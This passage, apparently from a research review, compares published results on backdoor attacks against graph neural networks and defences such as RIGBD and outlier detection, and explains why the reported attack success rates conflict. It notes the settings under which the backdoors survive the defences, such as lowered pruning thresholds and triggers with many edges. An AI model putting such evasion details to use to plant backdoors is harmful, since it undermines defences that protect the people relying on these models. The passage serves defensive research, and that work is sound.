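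The poisoning budget can't explain this, because three of the papers disagree despite poisoning the same number of nodes on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Zhao and colleagues used small budgets throughout, and RIGBD kept the success rate of all these attacks below 13%. Whether the defence also runs at test time doesn't matter either, because RIGBD's protection is built into the trained model.

Yang, Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to the strength of the attack. When they changed UGBA's budget from 40 poisoned nodes to 10 and a pruning threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, the ASR under RIGBD rose from 0.4% to 92.4%. They changed both settings at once, so this result doesn't separate their effects. Zhao and colleagues also used UGBA with 10 poisoned nodes, apparently on the same graph, but the ASR under RIGBD was only 7.2%. This suggests that the rise came from the threshold change, either alone or combined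 with the smaller budget.

They also suggest that RIGBD fails when many edges connect a trigger to its host. This might help explain the result on OGB-arxiv, where their version of DPGBA used three edges, but not the result on Cora, where it used one edge.

The attacks probably differed, since Yang, Tang and colleagues had tuned each one to be strong. Their version of GTA lowered clean accuracy on Cora from 83.6% to 75.9% with ten poisoned nodes, while Pan and colleagues poisoned forty nodes and their model was still 82.7% accurate. RIGBD can also give clean nodes high scores if an attack makes the predictions for them unstable.

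That would be serious because RIGBD takes the target category from the single highest-scoring node. If that node is clean, RIGBD may unlearn the wrong category and leave the backdoor in place. This would fit the results of Yang, Tang and colleagues, where UGBA kept an ASR above 92% on Cora and Pubmed but had 0% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. RIGBD also lowered clean accuracy on Pubmed by two to six points, which could happen if it unlearned correct labels. Counting how often RIGBD identified the right target would test this explanation.

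Other groups need to test PRAETORIAN's own average of 0.55%, since the gap depends so much on how researchers set up the attacks. RIGBD's results were even better in its own paper's tests.

### Why outlier detection gives conflicting results

OD's results are also inconsistent. The table shows UGBA's ASR against OD in four papers. The first three papers used one target category, and Li and colleagues used all the categories.

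| Graph | *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* | Pan and colleagues | Yang, Tang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | 0% | 23.5% | 52.3% | 89.7% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0% | 0.04% | 1.7% | 62.6% |

The Pubmed results probably differ partly because OD also removed triggers from new nodes at test time in the original tests, whereas Yang, Tang and colleagues applied it only during training. If some triggers remain in the training data, the model can learn the backdoor, and nothing then stops the attacker from using it.

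The same difference can't explain the results on OGB-arxiv, where OD left an ASR of only 1.7% even without running at test time. If Li and colleagues did run it at test time, their ASR should have been lower than that, but it was higher.

The larger number of triggers could again explain some of the gap. If Li and colleagues gave UGBA five-node triggers, as they did for EUMC, the 4,000 trigger nodes would almost fill OD's 3% quota of about 4,100 nodes. Even then, OD should have removed a large share of the triggers if it ranked them as outliers, but UGBA's ASR fell by only about one point.

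The attack or the detector must therefore have differed in some other way. Having several targets is unlikely to be the whole reason, because OD also failed in some tests with one target. In single-target tests by Yang, Tang and colleagues, GTA kept an ASR of 94.9% against OD on Pubmed, even though the quota was about four times the number of trigger nodes.

Part of the problem may be that Yang, Tang and colleagues tuned the defences on validation data without information about the triggers used at test time. This is realistic, but clean accuracy alone can't show how many outliers to remove, and it may favour settings that remove too few. In their tests against GTA on OGB-arxiv, OD had the opposite problem, eliminating the backdoor but lowering clean accuracy from 62.7% to 38.9%. This drop is unexplained, and Pan and colleagues measured 66.9% with OD.

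Running UGBA on the same copy of OGB-arxiv with one target and then with forty, while keeping the number of trigger nodes and the detector the same, would show how much the number of targets matters. Repeating both runs with OD switched off at test time would separate that effect from the effect on Pubmed.
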